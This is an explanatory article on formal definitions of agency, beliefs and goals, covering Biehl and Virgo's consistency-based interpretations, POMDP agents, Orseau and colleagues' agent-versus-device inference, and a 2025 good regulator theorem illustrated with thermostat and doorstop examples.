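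If the belief assigned to a state gives an input zero probability, both sides of the equation are zero, so the machine may do anything when that input arrives. The machine in the paper's example has three states. One expresses complete uncertainty between two hypotheses, and the other two each express certainty in a different one. When an input contradicts that certainty, the machine moves at random, and the interpretation is still consistent. The authors suggest that one could leave the belief undefined after such an input, or add further conditions.

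A machine can also have several interesting interpretations. Suppose a simpler counter stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. One can interpret it as deciding between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or with probability 1/4. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by three and each tail divides them by three, so the difference is enough to determine the odds. The original counter's state also determines this difference, so the same interpretation applies to it. One can therefore read its state (2,1) as Beta(3,2), which gives the next flip a 0.6 probability of heads, or as 75% confidence in the first of the two hypotheses, which gives a probability of 0.625. Both interpretations satisfy the equation, and measuring the counter's dynamics cannot rule out either one.

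### Adding goals and actions

A machine with a consistent interpretation has beliefs but no goals, and Virgo and colleagues call it a reasoner. To extend this account to agents, Biehl and Virgo use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard class of problems in which one chooses actions to earn reward without seeing the state of the world. A POMDP specifies how each action changes the hidden state, how probable each sensor value then is, and what reward each action brings in each hidden state. The goal is to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action depends on the past only through the current belief about the hidden state, so one can write a solution as a function π* from beliefs to actions.

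Biehl and Virgo give the machine an output that depends only on its state m, written ω(m), and treat the output as its action. They require that the beliefs satisfy the consistency equation, which now includes the effects of the actions, and that every action be optimal for the belief that the state expresses:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

They propose calling a system, together with such a POMDP, an agent. The machine never receives the rewards, which, like the hidden states, are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically. The definition adds the goal-directedness missing from Biehl's thesis. It also fits his guess there that goals should tie an entity's actions to its perceptions, because the inputs shape the beliefs and the beliefs determine the optimal actions.

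The paper's example uses a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978, with two hidden states, two actions and two sensor values. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which expresses the probability that the hidden state is 1. It outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0.1. The machine outputs action 1, after which the hidden state is 1 with probability

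0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47.

If sensor value 1 now arrives, which has probability 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2, Bayes' rule gives

(0.47 × 0.2) / (0.47 × 0.2 + 0.53 × 0.6) ≈ 0.228.

The machine's update rule moves m to the same value. This is above the threshold, so the next output is action 2.

In hidden state 1, action 1 costs 4 and action 2 costs nothing. In hidden state 2, action 1 gains 4 and action 2 gains 3. (The paper labels the figures as rewards, which reverses their meaning, but the machine's choices are optimal only if the figures are costs, as in Sondik's original problem.) If only the next step counted, action 1 would be the better choice up to m = 0.2. The actual threshold is lower because the solution includes later costs.

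The example proves that such machines exist. It helps less with recognising an agent in practice, because Biehl and Virgo built the machine from Sondik's solution and its state is the belief itself. Their definition also covers machines whose states only stand for beliefs, as the coin counter's do.

Their definition assumes that somebody has already separated the system from its surroundings and knows its physical dynamics, which they call "admittedly a strong assumption". It also requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action. They made these choices to be precise, and do not claim that the choices are realistic for living organisms or that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals. They expect other choices to lead to other notions of agent. Their definition does not depend on where a system came from, whereas one that Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in the same year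 takes into account the process that created the system.

### Judging from behaviour alone

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. One can work from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. He considered the intentional stance justified where it gives better predictions. As-if agency is based on this idea, and means treating a system as having beliefs and goals because that description fits its behaviour. McGregor, who worked at the University of Sussex, had published equations for as-if agency in 2017.

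Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs, and considers two families of explanation. A device follows a rule that maps what has happened so far to an output. An agent pursues a goal, with some allowance for mistakes. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | trajectory) = A / (A + D),

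where A and D are the probabilities of the observed outputs under the agent family and the device family.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to the cell in front and the last move, while each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device family made its path more than 100 million times as probable as the agent family did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent family made its path about 940 times as probable as the device family did. A roundabout route to the blue balloon, with 66 steps instead of 36, was still attributed to an agent. Random movement was attributed to a device with probability 0.92, although neither family explained it well.

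The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device explanation won if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent explanation won easily if they could switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions.

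Biehl and Virgo require an interpretation to be consistent with the system's physical dynamics, rather than to predict its behaviour better. They therefore need to know how the system works inside, whereas Orseau and colleagues need only its behaviour. Their approach also gives each internal state a meaning. Each proposed interpretation either passes or fails their test, with no tolerance for error and no measure of which interpretation is better. The triangle on its roundabout route would fail as an agent trying to reach the blue balloon as quickly as possible, unless a false belief about the grid made its detour optimal.

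### Whether the observer supplies the beliefs

The observer chooses the hidden variable, the model, the interpretation map and the rewards, so one could object that the beliefs and goals are the observer's invention. Virgo and colleagues concede that interpretation "unavoidably involves an element of choice", but they argue that the system's dynamics limit the choice. One can in principle measure how a machine updates its state, and so check whether a particular interpretation is consistent. The coin counter's dynamics, for example, rule out the interpretation on which (2,1) expresses certainty in two-thirds.

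This answer is sound for particular interpretations, but it does not separate agents from other things, because any deterministic machine satisfies the 2022 definition, including a stone described as one. To show this, one can take the hidden variable to be an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and interpret each state of the machine as certainty that the copy is in the same state. The machine and its copy always change state together, so this belief is always correct. One can then suppose that actions have no effect on the copy, and assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the machine takes in each state and 0 to all others. Every action the machine takes is then optimal, so it counts as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what it does.

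Ruling out such cases requires a reason to prefer some interpretations to others. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method gives simpler goals more weight, which would count against a goal that merely lists the machine's behaviour. Virgo and colleagues mention the idea that the best model is the one closest to the true environment, and think this idea may be important in Friston's theory. They also leave open that a system's history could determine the right interpretation, if its designer intended a particular one or evolution selected for it.

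## Models in regulators, and Biehl's present position (2025 to 2026)

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. They used "model" to mean roughly a simplified copy, in which each state of the regulator corresponds to a group of states of the system and the two change in step. They concluded that anyone who wants a good regulator has to build a model first. The claim influenced control theory and cognitive science, and it underlies some versions of the free energy principle. It also bears on Biehl's question, because it would let one infer from a system's success that the system represents its surroundings.

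The proof does not establish what the title claims. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Suppose a regulator picks at random between two responses that work equally well. It regulates perfectly, but its behaviour does not correspond to the state of the system, so it is not a model in the required sense. John Baez and John Wentworth had already pointed out this gap in blog posts. Artificial life researchers had also produced many agents that manage their tasks with no apparent model. Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, for example, steer towards a light simply because their light sensors drive their wheels.

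Biehl worked on the problem in two 2025 papers with Virgo, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci. Baltieri was at Araya, Biehl's former employer. Capucci was both at the University of Strathclyde and an independent researcher when the first paper appeared in March, but listed only the independent work on the second, in August. Virgo now had a post at the University of Hertfordshire as well as at ELSI. Both papers use interpretation maps, which assign beliefs to a system's states, either instead of or alongside Conant and Ashby's simplified copies.

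### The internal model principle

Control theorists have their own version of the claim, the internal model principle, which states that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them. Many cognitive scientists also think that brains contain models, often Bayesian ones. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) asked in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* whether these two uses of "model" are formally connected.

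They take up a version that J. S. A. Hepburn and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. It divides the world into an environment, a plant and a controller. The environment follows its own rules and disturbs the plant, which is the thing under control, while the controller observes the plant and acts on it. One system models another if there is a function μ from the states of the modelled system onto the states of the model such that

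μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x).

Simplifying a state and then moving the model forward one step gives the same result as moving the full system forward one step and then simplifying.

Suppose a disturbance cycles through four phases, 0, 1, 2 and 3. It pushes a platform left in phases 0 and 2 and right in phases 1 and 3. It also makes a noise in phase 0, which does not affect the platform. A controller can hold the platform still with only two states, "push right" and "push left", by alternating between them in step with the disturbance. The function μ sends phases 0 and 2 to "push right" and phases 1 and 3 to "push left". Phase 0 leads to phase 1, and "push right" leads to "push left", so the equation holds for phase 0. It also holds for the other phases.

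The principle assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, wherever it starts. It also assumes that the controller then stops responding to the plant and runs by itself, as the alternating controller does. Baltieri and colleagues prove from these assumptions that the controller models the full system, including the plant and the controller itself. Hepburn and Wonham's conclusion, that the controller models the environment, requires the further assumption that once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the plant and controller. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to motivate. They also point out that many controllers never stop responding. If noise keeps moving the plant within a tolerated margin, the controller has to keep reacting to hold it there.

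The paper connects such a model with beliefs by treating the set of all modelled-system states that μ maps to a given controller state as the controller's belief in that state. This belief is possibilistic, meaning that it lists the possible states without giving them probabilities. "Push right" then corresponds to the belief that the phase is 0 or 2, and "push left" to the belief that it is 1 or 3. The paper proves that beliefs obtained this way always satisfy a possibilistic version of the consistency equation. Any controller that has a model in the control theorists' sense can therefore also be read as performing a form of Bayesian filtering.

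It is a very limited form. Because μ sends each state of the modelled system to a single state of the controller, no two controller states can express beliefs that share a possibility, such as "0 or 1" and "1 or 2". The controller also ignores its observations. Someone who learned that the present phase was 0 could work out that phase 1 comes next, but the controller moves to a state that expresses "1 or 3" regardless. The interpretation is consistent only because it uses a blurred version of the disturbance, in which phases 0 and 2 may each lead to either 1 or 3, so learning the present phase does not help to predict the next one. If the controller had a separate state for each phase, the blurring would disappear, but every state would then express certainty and there would be nothing left to learn.

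Baltieri and colleagues conclude that control theory's notion of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. It leaves out the coin counter from the 2021 paper, for example, because the counter's beliefs overlap and change with each flip. The proof applies only to models of systems without inputs, so a more general result is needed to cover an agent that relies on its senses.

### A theorem for all good regulators

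The August paper provides one, without assuming that the controller stops responding or that the system settles down from every starting point. In its setup, an agent and an environment both change deterministically in discrete steps. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes in response and produces a sensor value, and then the agent's state changes too.

An observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as success. Using pairs lets the definition cover both a thermostat, which has to control the temperature of a room, and an animal, which has to control its own body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R, a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning that every pair in R leads to a pair in R. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves G.

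The belief assigned to an agent state x is the set of environment states that occur together with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner starts with a set of possible environment states, works out where each would lead given the action, and discards those that would have produced a different sensor value. The belief assigned to the agent's next state must contain every possibility that remains, but it can contain more, so the agent is allowed to forget.

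A simple thermostat shows how this works. It has two states, on and off. At each step the room warms by 1 degree if the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off, and the sensor then reads the new temperature. The thermostat switches off if the reading is 21 or more, switches on if it is 19 or less, and otherwise stays as it is. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. If the thermostat starts on at 19 degrees, the system goes round a loop:

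(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

These four pairs form a regulating set. "On" occurs with 19 and 20, so it means "19 or 20", and "off" means "20 or 21".

Suppose the thermostat is on and its belief is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After one step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, only 21 remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", contains 21, as required. If the sensor reads 20, the thermostat stays on, and its new belief, "19 or 20", contains 20. In both cases the update loses information, because the reading gave the exact temperature and the new belief allows two. If the sensor instead gave the temperature from before the change, the thermostat would react a step late and the room would swing between 18 and 22 degrees.

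The internal model principle does not cover this thermostat, which never stops responding to the room. Its beliefs overlap at 20 degrees, and the sensor reading determines which belief comes next, two features that the control theorists' models lack.

Every forward-closed set R gives a consistent set of beliefs. To prove this, suppose the pair (x, y) leads to (x′, y′). Forward closure requires that if (x, y) is in R, then (x′, y′) is too. By the definition of ψ, this means that if y is in ψ(x), then y′ is in ψ(x′). This is the rule for updating beliefs, since y′ is where the possibility y leads and x′ is the agent's state after the corresponding sensor value. The two conditions are therefore equivalent.

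Goals enter in a similar way. For each agent state x, the observer collects the environment states that G allows:

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

Since R lies within G, every possibility in ψ(x) is also in φ(x). The agent therefore always believes that its goal is met and that its next action will keep it met. For the thermostat, φ is "19, 20 or 21" in both states, which includes every temperature that either belief allows. Biehl and Virgo's 2022 definition of an agent required the observer to find a POMDP that the system solves optimally. Here the agent only needs to stay within the good set, and the beliefs follow from its success.

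### What the beliefs are worth

If the system starts in R, the agent's beliefs are true as well as consistent, because the actual environment state is always among those the agent considers possible. The chain example in the *Technical Critique* had no such guarantee. Beliefs can also be false here when the system is outside R. For example, if the thermostat is off at 19 degrees, its state still means "20 or 21". The room then cools to 18, a reading that this belief rules out, and the update rule does not constrain what happens after such a reading. Here the thermostat switches on, and one step later it is back in the loop.

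Virgo and colleagues undertook the work partly to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 monograph and find out "what it's really saying". Friston's theory obtains beliefs from a system's steady state in a way that resembles how the theorem obtains them from R, but Virgo and colleagues do not know whether the two are related more precisely.

The theorem also applies to an animal that regulates only its own body temperature. Its good set places no conditions on the environment, but its regulating set still pairs each state of the animal with certain environment states. An agent that succeeds in regulating itself can therefore be read as having beliefs about the outside world. Biehl and his coauthors suggest a connection with enactivism, a school of cognitive science in which meaning comes from an organism's need to maintain itself. Enactivists tend to distrust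 talk of internal models, but these models describe the dynamics and need not be mechanisms inside the animal.

The observer still has to choose an interpretation. If the goal for the thermostat were 18 to 22 degrees, the original loop would still be a regulating set, but so would a larger set in which "on" means "18 to 21" and "off" means "19 to 22". The larger set covers more starting points but gives vaguer beliefs. Virgo and colleagues do not regard either reading as the correct one. The environment in the theorem can also be imaginary, so an agent that would succeed in an imaginary environment can be read as having a model of it, whatever environment the agent is actually in.

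Noise remains a problem, as it was for the exact Bayesian version. Virgo and colleagues expect the theorem to extend easily to systems with several possible next states, but say that an extension to probabilities is not obvious. If the thermostat had a one-in-a-million chance of missing each high reading, a run of misses could take the room to any temperature. No regulating set would then exist for a limited temperature range, so the thermostat would not count as a good regulator even if it kept the room comfortable for years.

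### The doorstop

A doorstop holds a door open just by being there. It has one state, no senses and no choice of action, but it meets the definition of a good regulator, so the theorem implies that it has a model of its environment. This seems like a reason to reject the theorem, or at least its notion of a model.

Virgo and colleagues discuss this case and accept the result. The doorstop's only state expresses the belief that the environment is somewhere in R. Every state in R leads to a state in R, so the belief stays correct and never needs revising. The model may be a complicated description of doors and draughts, but none of that complexity depends on the doorstop's state. They call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

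Virgo and colleagues' contrasting example is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. A model that the theorem assigns to the detective should reflect what the detective has found out, because success depends on a close exchange between the detective's state and the state of the world. They call this intertwinedness. They place many systems between the two extremes, including the artificial life agents that seemed to work without a model. In their account, those agents do have models, though some may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should start by building a model, although they hold that a good regulator can always be interpreted as having one.

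The reply saves the theorem, but it makes "has a model" a much weaker statement than it sounds. The statement is true of every good regulator, and an observer can make anything a good regulator by choosing a goal that every possible state satisfies. The useful distinction is now between trivial and non-trivial models. The thermostat's model is clearly less trivial than the doorstop's, because the thermostat's belief changes with what it senses, but the paper does not define a measure of how much less.

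Virgo and colleagues list the choices an observer must make: where the agent's boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is supposed to do it. They also consider ways to remove the observer. One could study all possible boundaries, goals and regulating sets together, find a numerical score that ranks some choices above others, or follow biology and define the good set as all states in which the system still exists. Biehl's thesis had left open whether an agent's goals must be its own in this sense.

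### Post, funding and views on AI

Biehl was at Cross Labs in August 2025, the latest date for which his post is confirmed. Both 2025 papers acknowledge two grants from the John Templeton Foundation. Of the four authors, grant 62229 supported Biehl and Virgo, and grant 62828 supported only Biehl.

Biehl has made no known public statement on AI safety, and his documented link to the field is narrow. Simon McGregor, Virgo and a co-author who publishes as timorl thank him for feedback in two papers they wrote to formalise Dennett's intentional stance. PIBBSS and ACS, two groups connected with research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), supported that work. Biehl and his co-authors mention machine learning only briefly in the August paper, where they suggest that their theorem could provide a theoretical basis for attempts to extract Bayesian models or models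 of the world from agents trained on many tasks.
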